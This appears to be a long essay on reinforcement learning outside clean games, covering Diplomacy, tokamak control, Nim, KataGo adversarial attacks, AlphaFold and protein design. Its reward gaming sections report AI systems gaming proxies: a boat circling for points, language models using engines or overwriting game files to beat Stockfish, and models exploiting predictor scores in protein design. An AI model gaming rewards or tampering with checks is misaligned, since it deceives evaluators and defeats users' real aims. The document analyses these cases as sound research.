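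This problem does not arise in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, because an equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent and a program need not know how people play. With seven players, an equilibrium strategy has no such guarantee. DORA had the exact rules and result, but the other players were also part of its environment, and self-play did not simulate them accurately.

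Human data can supply the missing conventions. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes agents that try to maximise

expected score − λ · D(π, τ)

where π is the agent's policy, τ is a policy that imitates people, D measures how far π departs from τ, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With a large λ the agent plays like a person, and with λ at zero this becomes ordinary self-play. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, two agents of this kind ranked first and third.

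Cicero, a program from Meta, also had to negotiate in English. It inferred the other players' intentions from their conversations, planned its moves, and wrote messages to support the plan (*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, 2022). Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than double the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than once. Reinforcement learning improved Cicero's choice of moves, but its language model learned to write messages by imitating people. Cicero is therefore good evidence that a planner can use language to pursue its plans, but it does little to show that reinforcement learning can teach persuasion or tact.

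### A physical system that the simulator only approximates

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields for nuclear fusion research. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) notes that instabilities can grow within milliseconds, so the controller has to keep adjusting the voltages on the magnetic coils. Learning by trial and error on the machine is impractical. The TCV tokamak in Lausanne, for example, can sustain a plasma for only about three seconds at a time.

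In 2022 Jonas Degrave and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a controller in simulation and then ran it on the TCV tokamak without further training. A single neural network used magnetic measurements to set the voltages for 19 coils. It held the plasma in several shapes and briefly kept two plasmas in the vessel at once. The reward depended on how closely quantities such as the plasma's shape, position and current matched their targets.

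The team dealt with its simulator's known errors in several ways. Between training episodes, it randomly varied plasma properties that it could not predict, such as electrical resistance, so the controller had to cope with the whole range. It also added noise and delays to the simulated equipment. When the plasma entered conditions that the simulator modelled badly, the team ended the episode, which taught the controller to avoid those conditions and made it harder to exploit the simulator's mistakes during training.

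*Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023) lists limited accuracy, persistent errors and long training for each new task as disadvantages of the first controllers compared with conventional ones. Its improved method made the plasma's shape up to 65% more accurate in simulation and cut training time to a third or less. Experiments on TCV supported the simulated results.

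The 2025 work on the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego trained its controller in a simulator that models the plasma's kinetic evolution as well as its magnetic behaviour. *Plasma Shape Control via Zero-shot Generative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead uses experimental data from the Chinese tokamak HL-3. Both approaches can narrow the gap between the simulation and the real machine.

### A clean game in which the method struggles

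Nim has exact rules, no hidden information and a clear winner. Players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. It is an impartial game, meaning that both players always have the same moves available.

The winning strategy has been public since 1901. Write the heap sizes in binary, one above the other, and move so that every column contains an even number of ones. From heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the winning move is to take the whole heap of 9:

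| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim. Its value network classified positions as winning or losing with 90% accuracy with five heaps, a little over 60% with six, and about 50% with seven, which is no better than guessing. The seven-heap game has only 645,120 positions, but the program failed to identify any of the three winning opening moves after more than four million simulations.

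More search did not always help with five heaps either. In one position, the policy network gave a losing move a probability of 97.4% and the only winning move a very low probability, so the search visited the winning move about nine times in four million simulations.

Zhou and Riis blame parity, meaning whether a number is odd or even. Covering one heap in Nim may leave no clue about who is winning, whereas a Go board with one corner covered still gives a good idea of who is ahead. Neural networks have difficulty learning functions of this kind, and early self-play makes it harder because weak players often lose from winning positions, which mislabels those positions.

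Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, Zhou and Riis replaced the networks with lookup tables in the five-heap game, and the program chose the best move about twice as often, although the value network did about as well as its table. In the second, they gave each player separate heaps, which removed the need to calculate parity, and the original program learned the best strategy within ten rounds of training.

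These experiments used a small network and at most 100 simulations per move, compared with AlphaZero's 800, and Zhou and Riis do not claim that the method can never master Nim. Changing the network's input may be enough to make it work. In *NIM*, a web page accompanying later work by Riis, a network given only the current position stays near chance, while one also given the previous position can learn a simple rule for responding to the last move.

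The program's rating against its own earlier versions rose during training, even where its judgement of positions remained poor. Zhou and Riis therefore distinguish between a champion, which wins from the normal starting position, and an expert, which finds the best move in any legal position. Self-play rewards becoming a champion and may never produce an expert. In one chess position, Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, examined more than a million positions and still missed a forced checkmate in five moves. A conventional chess program would typically find that checkmate almost at once.

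### Which conveniences could be replaced

| System | Missing convenience | Main replacement | What remained exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Rules for the search | A learned model | The practice game and its score |
| OpenAI Five | An early result | Hand-set rewards and computing power | The game software and the winner |
| AlphaStar | A small action space and a full view | Human games and a league | The game software and the winner |
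| Cicero | Opponents that self-play can imitate | Human games and messages | The rules and the final score |
| Plasma controller | A perfect simulator | Random variation and avoidance of bad regions | Numerical targets for the plasma |

Computing power was a good substitute for human data when practice was easy to provide and the program could eventually find good actions on its own. Human data mattered most when the program could not find them, either because useful sequences of actions were too rare or because the right action depended on what people would do. The plasma controller needed experts who knew where the simulator was wrong, and that knowledge may be hard to get in fields where the physics is less settled.

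Every system in the table had a measurable final aim. If OpenAI's reward for gold had been a mistake, the team would have seen it in lost games, just as the plasma researchers would have seen a faulty simulator's effects in the experiments on TCV. These successes are therefore encouraging for tasks with poor simulators or late results, but they provide little evidence about tasks where the final score is a matter of opinion.

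## Reward gaming inside games

Many video games award points during play, and the strategy that earns the most points does not always win. A program trained on points has a perfect simulator, closed rules and an exact reward, but that reward is only a proxy for winning. AlphaZero avoided this problem because its reward was the result of the game.

### The boat that never finished

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game. Most players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes what happened when OpenAI included the game in an internal test of racing skill, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race.

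The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It drove in a large circle and timed its turns to hit each target just as it came back. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players. OpenAI suggested having such an agent imitate people, most of whom would try to finish the race, or having people rate some of its races.

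*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) treats the targets in the boat-racing game CoastRunners as reward shaping, which means giving rewards for intermediate steps to make a distant goal easier to learn. OpenAI Five's rewards for gold and towers had the same purpose. Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged if each step's extra reward is Φ(after) − Φ(before), where Φ is some measure of progress. (If later rewards are discounted, Φ(after) must be multiplied by the same discount factor.) The extra rewards around any closed loop then cancel. If the boat had earned points for each metre it moved forward along the course and lost the same number for each metre it moved back, a lap of the lagoon would have earned nothing. Instead, it earned points for hitting targets, so every lap added to its score.

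The boat is one of several such cases. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, cite earlier work in which agents circled for small repeated rewards in the Atari games Elevator Action, Kangaroo and Bank Heist. They also mention a hide-and-seek game in which the hiders learned to run away endlessly, until the designers penalized leaving the play area.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

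Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Let J_true(π) be the average total reward that policy π earns under the true reward, and J_proxy(π) the average total it earns under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

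J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then improves the score but makes the real outcome worse. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the rewards are unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans a house. Suppose a clean attic is worth 1 to the owner, a clean bedroom 1.5 and a clean kitchen 3, but the proxy just counts clean rooms. Three of the robot's possible policies compare as follows:

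| Policy | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Clean the kitchen | 1 | 3 |
| Clean the attic and bedroom | 2 | 2.5 |

If training moves the robot down this table, the proxy rises at every step, while the true reward rises to 3 and then falls to 2.5. That fall in true reward while the proxy still rises is a small case of over-optimisation. A hackable proxy does not always lead to gaming, though. A robot with time to clean all three rooms would get the best possible total under both rewards.

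If the kitchen is worth only 2, any two rooms are worth more than any single room, so counting rooms is unhackable as long as the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. It becomes hackable again if the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans the attic, and cleans the bedroom one time in ten, averages 1.1 on the proxy and 1.15 on the true reward. A robot that cleans only the kitchen scores lower on the proxy, at 1, but higher on the true reward, at 2.

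The main theorem generalises this. A reward is trivial on a set of policies if every policy in the set earns the same amount, and two rewards are equivalent if they rank the policies in the same order. In any environment with finitely many states and actions, if a set of policies contains an open set, then any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on the larger set are equivalent on it. Roughly, a set of policies is open if any small enough change to the action probabilities of a policy in the set gives another policy in the set.

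The reason is that total reward is a weighted sum:

J(π) = Σ R(s,a) · F_π(s,a)

Here R(s,a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and F_π(s,a) is the average number of times policy π does this, with later visits counting less if the algorithm discounts. Each total reward therefore increases fastest in one fixed direction in the space of visit counts. If the proxy and the true reward have different directions, some small change raises one and lowers the other, and that change is always possible within an open set.

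Considering only policies that score within a fixed margin of the best doesn't make a proxy safe, because that set, like the set of all policies, contains an open set. Skalse and colleagues proved that a finite list of policies does allow proxies that are safe without being equivalent to the true reward, though *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected the conditions. The policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Any two policies fail this condition, so a proxy that tells them apart must either agree with the true reward or reverse it.

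Nearly every intermediate score in a game counts as hackable by this standard, including OpenAI Five's rewards, which worked well. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict", because it covers policies that training would almost certainly never find, such as one that neglects the dishes and solves climate change. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also objects that knowing a proxy is hackable is not enough to predict whether the policy it produces will do good or harm.

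*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a test that comes closer to ordinary usage. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to less true reward than the base policy earns. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes the condition as

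J_true(π*_proxy) < J_true(π_base)

where π*_proxy is the best policy under the proxy. A robot that cleans all three rooms passes this test. The boat fails it if human players are the base policy and those with higher scores also tend to race better.

### Sudden failures in more capable agents

Pan and colleagues tested how often faulty proxies cause harm. They trained agents in four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each of nine proxies, they also measured a true reward that the agent did not train on. They then made the agents more capable, mainly by making their neural networks 100 to 10,000 times larger.

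| Simulation | Fault in the proxy | Did true reward fall? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | No | No |
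| COVID | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | A penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars merging onto a highway, and its proxy reward was the average speed of all vehicles. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. This let the many cars already on the highway move faster, which raised the average speed, but the average commute took longer because the people on the ramp were stuck. Extrapolating from the smaller networks would not have predicted this change.

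Proxies that measured the right things with the wrong weights did harm in one case out of four. Those that measured something else, or measured in only part of the area, did harm in four out of five. Nine hand-picked cases are only weak evidence of a pattern, and the table leaves out some failures. Longer training on the Riverraid proxy for smooth movement eventually reduced the true reward, although larger networks did not. Some Riverraid agents also exploited a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

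Some of the failures involve no loophole. In the glucose simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they had defined the true reward as cost to a patient with little money. Another patient might prefer the larger networks' treatment.

These experiments are nearly five years old, and they used small networks that learned each task from scratch. Later work on language models partly agrees. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), the true reward levelled off or fell when models began to cheat during training. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters had a hacking rate of 8%, while models with 7 to 8 billion had rates of 45% to 50%. But *SpecBench* (2026) found that stronger coding models relied less on satisfying only the visible tests, though even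 the strongest did so to some extent. Greater capability helps a model find loopholes, but it also makes the intended solution easier to reach, so its overall effect probably depends on the task.

### A correct reward and a weak policy

KataGo's reward was the result of the game, so it did not have this fault, but KataGo could still lose to a program that amateurs can beat. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, researchers trained this program against a fixed copy of KataGo. During its tree search, the attacker used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query the network but could not access its parameters.

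The first attack exploited the scoring rules. The attacker secured one corner and left stones scattered through KataGo's much larger territory. KataGo then passed, as a human player might in a position that looks won, and the attacker passed too, ending the game. Under Tromp–Taylor scoring the scattered stones counted as alive, so KataGo received no points for the territory around them. The attack won 99.9% of games against the strongest KataGo network of the time when that network played without search. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

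KataGo should have captured the stones before passing. It would have won under human scoring, but it had trained under a range of rules that included the ones used here, and the researchers had configured it to use them and turned off its options for human-style play. When they stopped KataGo from passing until doing so could no longer change the result, the attacker lost all 1,000 games. In some standoffs, though, whoever moves first loses stones, and the patch forced KataGo to move when it should have passed.

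A second attack, trained against the patched version, exposed a more serious weakness. The attacker leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the method from game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server in more than 90% of games. The researcher also won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

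KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of self-play games from ring positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One alternated between training the attacker and training the defender over nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table combines their results with those of the earlier study.

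| Defence | Attack | KataGo's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ring | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| None | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| Ring positions, May 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| More positions, May 2024 | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 56% |
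| Nine rounds of training | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences worked against known attacks and made new ones harder to find, but none withstood every new attacker. More search also helped, but the undefended KataGo still lost most games with ten million simulations per move, a search that can take over an hour on good home hardware.

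In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues report that a network mixing convolutional and transformer layers cut the attack's success rate from 70% to 24%. They tested it on 24 existing attack games and did not train a new attacker against it. Defenders had repeatedly beaten old attacks and then lost to new ones, so this result is weak evidence that the network is secure.

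The vision transformer's defeats suggest that convolutional networks are not the main cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an opponent that plays the same way may never explore the positions that would expose a shared weakness. Large rings are rare in ordinary self-play, so the network gets little training in evaluating them. KataGo is another example of what Zhou and Riis call a champion that is not an expert.

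The boat circling in the lagoon received a high reward for bad behaviour, so more training on the same reward would have made it better at circling. When KataGo fell to a ring attack, it correctly received a loss, and more training could in principle fix the mistake if it included the right positions. Designers should change the reward in cases like the boat's, and the opponents or training data in cases like KataGo's.

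The researchers wanted a program that could beat KataGo, so the attacker's reward matched their aim. The attacker would be a case of reward gaming if they had wanted a good Go player, since beating one particular opponent is only a proxy for playing well.

### Chess on a computer the player can control

AlphaZero could affect a chess game only by choosing legal moves. A language model that plays through a computer's command line may also be able to run other programs and edit files, and so affect the game in ways the rules of chess don't allow. In 2025 Palisade Research told several models to beat the chess program Stockfish, and many of them cheated by using Stockfish to find moves or overwriting the game's files, Fortune (2025) reported. Winning is the right goal in such a test, but a model that can edit the files can make them show a win when it hasn't won the game.

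Unlike the boat, which learned its behaviour by training on the CoastRunners score, these models were following written instructions and did not learn from the games. Whatever inclined them to cheat came from their earlier training.

In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Minh Hoang (2026) reran Dean Valentine's more recent chess experiment on OpenAI's Astra model. The instructions described a test of "your ability to play chess" in which only a win earned a point. Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never mentioned the engine in its final answer.

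Hoang then asked whether "your ability" clearly excluded the engine, since OpenAI trains Astra to use tools. After Hoang added a file defining ability as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, Astra used the engine in none of five games. Hoang next tried 41 shorter wordings and tested the five most promising in ten new games each. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" alone reduced engine use to one game in ten. Astra won one of those ten games and lost the other nine.

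None of the new wordings forbade the engine, and a win was still the only way to earn a point. So once the purpose of the test was clearer, Astra gave up points it could easily have won. This is good evidence that ambiguity explained most of its engine use in this experiment, though Hoang tested only one model on one task. Ambiguity is a much weaker explanation for overwriting the game's files, which few people would consider part of playing chess.

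*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five language models in text games with planted loopholes. Telling the models to obey the rules reduced cheating but did not end it, and most models cheated more as the games became harder. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of the wider evidence, accepts that models can behave in these ways and treats how often they would do so in natural conditions as the main open question.

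Hoang would reserve the word "cheating" for clear violations of stated constraints. Brendan Long objected in a reply that a tester can try many wordings and see which one works, but someone using an AI for real work needs to know beforehand that it will do what they meant. Hoang's standard is useful for deciding whether a model knowingly broke a rule, while Long's objection matters for deciding whether people can rely on it.

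Krakovna and colleagues judge behaviour by whether it achieves the intended outcome, so Astra's engine use counts as gaming if the tester wanted to measure unaided play, whether or not Astra could have known this. They place AlphaGo's Move 37 on the same spectrum as a robot arm that was rewarded only for the height of a Lego brick's underside and flipped the brick over instead of stacking it. They know of no objective way to separate inventive solutions from gaming. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, counts behaviour as reward hacking only when optimisation favours outputs that raise the proxy while making the true reward worse. This definition works for Go, where everyone agrees on the true reward, but applying it to the chess test requires first deciding whether using an engine counts as playing well.

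## Protein folding and what AlphaFold took from the game programs

Predicting the shape of a protein is closer to a game than most scientific problems, because there is usually a right answer. A protein is a chain built from 20 kinds of amino acid, and many of these chains each fold into a characteristic three-dimensional structure. A prediction program receives the sequence of amino acids and predicts the positions of the atoms in the folded chain. Laboratories can measure the true positions, but a single protein can take years.

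A program cannot feasibly find a protein's structure by trying every possible shape. DeepMind's 2020 announcement, *AlphaFold*, cites Cyrus Levinthal's 1969 estimate that a typical protein could take 10^300 shapes, far more than the number of positions in Go. Real proteins fold, some within milliseconds, because physical forces push them towards a low-energy state. A program could in principle simulate those forces, but *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that this has proved very difficult even for moderate-sized proteins, because the simulations need too much computation and the models of the physics are not accurate enough. Protein folding therefore had no equivalent of Go's exact simulator.

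### Learning from known structures

AlphaFold 2, the 2020 version of DeepMind's program, learned from data instead. The public Protein Data Bank then held about 170,000 structures, the product of decades of laboratory work. Jumper and colleagues trained the program on structures released by the end of April 2018 and tested it on later ones.

The network receives a protein's own sequence, the sequences of related proteins, and sometimes the structures of a few of those relatives. The related sequences contain clues about shape because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over evolution, so positions that vary together are probably close together. AlphaFold 2 is much less accurate when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences.

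During training, the program lines up the predicted and measured structures at one amino acid and measures how far each predicted atom is from its true position. It then repeats this for every other amino acid. In simplified form, the main loss is

loss = average over k and i of min(d_ki, d_max)

where d_ki is the error in the position of atom i when the structures are lined up at amino acid k, and d_max is a cap on how much any one error can count. A stretch of 256 amino acids has about 2,000 atoms, which gives roughly half a million distances. The loss shows directly which atoms are in the wrong place and by how much, so AlphaFold 2 avoids the credit assignment problem that AlphaZero faced.

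AlphaFold was trained by supervised learning, which means learning to reproduce known answers, as AlphaGo did at first with human games. Jumper and colleagues write that their network can reach high accuracy "using only supervised learning on PDB data" (the PDB is the Protein Data Bank). They describe no reward, policy or self-play in the training.

The step that most resembles self-play is self-distillation, which further improved accuracy. The team used a trained network to predict structures for 355,993 sequences without measured structures and kept the high-confidence predictions. They then trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75% of its training examples from these predictions and 25% from measured structures. The first network had used all the available related sequences, while the new one saw only a sample, so it had to learn to reach the same answer from less information.

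In self-play, though, the result of each game exposes mistakes in the network's evaluations. There is no such check for a protein whose structure hasn't been measured, so AlphaFold's second network could learn confident errors from the first network's predictions. Filtering those predictions and mixing in measured structures reduce this risk but don't eliminate it.

### A test with hidden answers

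Every two years since 1994, the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction (CASP) has given research groups the sequences of proteins whose structures are not yet public. Laboratories have only just measured these structures or are still working on them. CASP's main score is the Global Distance Test (GDT), which runs from 0 to 100. *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* gives the formula as

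GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where Pₙ is the percentage of amino acids within n ångströms (Å) of the correct position. A carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. A prediction with 70% of its amino acids within 1 Å, 85% within 2 Å, 95% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å would score 87.5. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, considers a score of about 90 competitive with laboratory measurements.

The first AlphaFold entered CASP13 in 2018. It made the best prediction for 25 of 43 test proteins, compared with 3 for the next-best method, but its median error was 6.6 Å, according to Rothman's *Starting at Go* (2023). AlphaFold 2, a completely different model, entered CASP14 in 2020. Its median score was 92.4 overall and 87.0 in the most difficult category. Its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next-best method. Jumper and colleagues also tested it on 3,144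 newer protein chains without a close match in the training data and found a median error of 1.46 Å.

CASP is hard to game because teams submit only a few predictions for each protein and learn their scores after the contest. Reward gaming usually takes many scored attempts, which is how the CoastRunners boat learned to circle in a lagoon for points. The correct structures come from laboratories, so teams cannot influence them. AlphaFold 2 also trained on a different measure from GDT, the one CASP reported, so its score is unlikely to have come from a quirk of GDT.

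### How much came from AlphaGo

Hassabis presents AlphaFold as a descendant of AlphaGo, and the two projects are historically connected. In Scientific American's *One of the Biggest Problems in Biology Has Finally Been Solved*, he recalls that the project started roughly the day after the team returned from the match in Seoul, when he and David Silver were discussing what to do next. Silver co-wrote the 2021 AlphaFold paper, as did Oriol Vinyals, who worked on AlphaStar. Protein folding also met Hassabis's three conditions, with data taking the place of a simulator.

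Games may also have helped in a less obvious way. After CASP13, the team decided that the first AlphaFold would never be accurate enough and started again. The new system was worse than the old one for six months to a year. Hassabis told Scientific American that DeepMind's experience with games helped then, because he had seen earlier projects get through similar periods.

Hassabis's broader claim, that both programs use a learned model to guide a search, is literally true of AlphaGo but only loosely true of AlphaFold 2. Related sequences and known bond angles do narrow the range of plausible structures, as he says. Jumper and colleagues found that, for one difficult protein, the network rearranged parts of the structure through many layers before reaching a final one. But it was refining a single structure, not comparing alternatives as AlphaZero's tree search does. DeepMind came closest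 to comparing alternatives when it ran five trained networks on each protein and used the most confident prediction.

The first AlphaFold did not use tree search either. According to *Deep Learning-Based Advances in Protein Structure Prediction*, its network predicted the distances and angles within a protein, and an optimisation procedure then adjusted the structure to fit them.

Much of what made AlphaFold 2 work came from biology and physics. Researchers were using correlated mutations to predict structures years before DeepMind took up the problem. John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold 2 team, had worked on proteins at D. E. Shaw Research and then completed a doctorate in chemistry. After CASP14, before DeepMind had published its method in full, David Baker's protein-design group at the University of Washington built RoseTTAFold, a program that came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. Although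 the group borrowed ideas that DeepMind had outlined at the contest, its success suggests that a team could get most of the result without a background in game-playing programs.

AlphaFold took its choice of problem, some of its people and the idea of learning to narrow a huge search from the Go work, but not the training algorithm. It is therefore good evidence for Hassabis's way of choosing problems, but very little evidence about whether reinforcement learning works outside games.

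### What a correct structure leaves out

AlphaFold 2 learned to predict the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, which is a narrower aim than understanding proteins. Soft Machines' *AI and the problems of protein folding* lists at least four problems of protein folding and describes only structure prediction as solved. The other three are how a chain finds its way to its final shape, what disordered proteins do, and how misfolded proteins cause disease. About 30% of the proteins in human cells are disordered and so have no single structure to predict. Rothman compares AlphaFold to Kepler's laws, which predicted the orbits of the planets before Newton explained them.

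A drug designer needs a molecule that binds to its target, changes what the target does and is safe for patients, and GDT measures none of these. AlphaFold 3 and similar "co-folding" models go one step further than AlphaFold 2 by predicting how a protein fits together with a ligand, a smaller molecule that binds to it.

*Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) tested four of these models on altered proteins. One protein was CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. The researchers replaced the 11 amino acids that hold ATP in place with phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to fill the pocket. Two of the models still put the ATP entirely inside the pocket, and the other two placed it close to its old position. Some of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms. In a physics simulation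 of the altered protein, the ATP did not stay bound.

Another of their tests is less convincing. When they substituted glycine, which has almost no side chain, all four models left the ATP where it was. But in the simulation, the ATP was still bound 42% of the time, compared with 61% for the normal protein, so the models' predictions may have been partly right.

The researchers then made three kinds of change to the binding sites of 285 complexes. With each kind, AlphaFold 3 left the ligand in the same position in more than half of the cases it had originally predicted correctly. Masters and colleagues suggest that this happens because a few mutations hardly affect which related proteins the program finds in its databases, so the model receives almost the same input as before.

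Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, found a related weakness when they tested models on 2,600 complexes that became public later than the models' training data. The more a complex resembled something in the training data, the more accurate the predictions were. The models usually found the right pocket but had difficulty placing the ligand when it bound there in an unfamiliar way. A newer model with over 25,000 more database entries to learn from did not seem to do better on unfamiliar complexes. A test on new structures can be easier than it looks, because many new complexes closely resemble old ones.

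These failures resemble KataGo's failure to recognize ring attacks more than the boat's circling. The models were trained on the right target, but with too few examples of unusual cases. The models can also be useful without being right about the physics. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* cites earlier work in which researchers searched for new ligands using AlphaFold 2's predictions and did about as well as with measured structures.

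### Confidence as a score to optimise

AlphaFold 2 estimates the accuracy of its prediction at each amino acid with a score called pLDDT. The score was fairly reliable for the natural proteins that Jumper and colleagues tested. Protein designers look for a sequence that will fold into a chosen shape or bind a chosen target. They cannot make every candidate in a laboratory, so they now use a predictor's confidence as a proxy for success.

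Structure predictors work well as filters for protein designs. *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning* reports that using AlphaFold 2 or RoseTTAFold to screen designs from an older, energy-based method raised the success rate nearly tenfold. The older method had not optimised its designs for either predictor's confidence.

Optimising confidence directly is riskier. In *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022) tried to design symmetric complexes of identical chains. Their program started with random sequences and changed them step by step to increase AlphaFold 2's confidence and the symmetry of the predicted structure. The team tried to produce 150 high-confidence designs in bacteria. Almost none yielded a useful amount of soluble protein, and none of those that did passed both of the team's structural checks.

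Wicky and colleagues suspected that the search had found "adversarial sequences", which the predictor rates highly although they have unrealistic physical properties. A second predictor was not confident about most of them. The team kept the predicted shapes but used another network, ProteinMPNN, to write new sequences for them. This time 71 of 96 designs produced plenty of soluble protein, and at least 21 formed complexes with the right number of chains. Seven crystal structures closely matched the designs. The original search, which used no reinforcement learning, had found good shapes but over-optimised the sequences.

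Language models can exploit the same proxy. In *RosettaSearch*, Kshirsagar, Nie and colleagues (2026) had language models revise protein sequences using scores from a structure predictor. The models repeated short patterns known to score well, added long runs of the amino acid alanine, and proposed sequences that were much too short or too long. When they had access to the natural protein's sequence, they sometimes just returned it. Kshirsagar and colleagues call this reward hacking. They gave the models written feedback about repetition and length, and checked the results with a different predictor, which confirmed most of the improvement. This check is useful, but the two predictors were trained on much the same public structures and may share some mistakes.

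Researchers have also applied game-style search to protein design. *Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion with Multiple Experts for Protein Design* (2025) combines tree search with a reward that includes pLDDT. Unlike the result of a chess game, this reward can be high for a protein that does not work.

Predictors also disagree about which designs are good. *ProtDBench* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) applied several predictors to designs that a laboratory had already tested for binding to a target protein. Each predictor's top 1% of designs contained a largely different set of true binders. Using the same predictor to create and judge designs can therefore make a method look better than it is. *Fast and Ultra-Capable Protein Design* raises this possibility about methods that optimise AlphaFold's confidence.

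Designers have adapted to these problems. According to *Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design*, the popular program BindCraft optimises AlphaFold 2's confidence, rewrites the parts of the sequence away from the binding surface with another network, and then checks the result with a version of AlphaFold 2 that was not trained on protein complexes. BindCraft's developers report that between 10% and 100% of its designs succeeded in experiments (*One shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (2025)).

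In August 2026, Anthropic reported a larger laboratory test in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026). Its Claude models designed proteins to bind to 15 targets and ranked the designs mainly by the combined confidence of three predictors. Two outside laboratories tested the designs without knowing their ranks. Of 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound to their target. Among the designs Claude ranked first, 49% bound, so the ranking was informative but far from reliable. For one target, none of the designs bound.

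The laboratories measured binding, which is only one of the things a drug must do, and nobody determined the structure of any of the designs. The tests covered only 1,320 attempts, whereas AlphaZero played millions of games. Designers still have to rely on a predictor's confidence to decide which few proteins to make.

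## Treating algorithm design and proof as games

A computer can check a sorting program or a formal proof without the laboratory tests that a protein design needs, so a system that searches for programs or proofs can make millions of attempts, as AlphaZero did with Go. DeepMind built three systems that, like AlphaZero, combine a neural network, a tree search and training on their own attempts. AlphaTensor looks for ways to multiply matrices, AlphaDev writes short sorting programs, and AlphaProof proves theorems.

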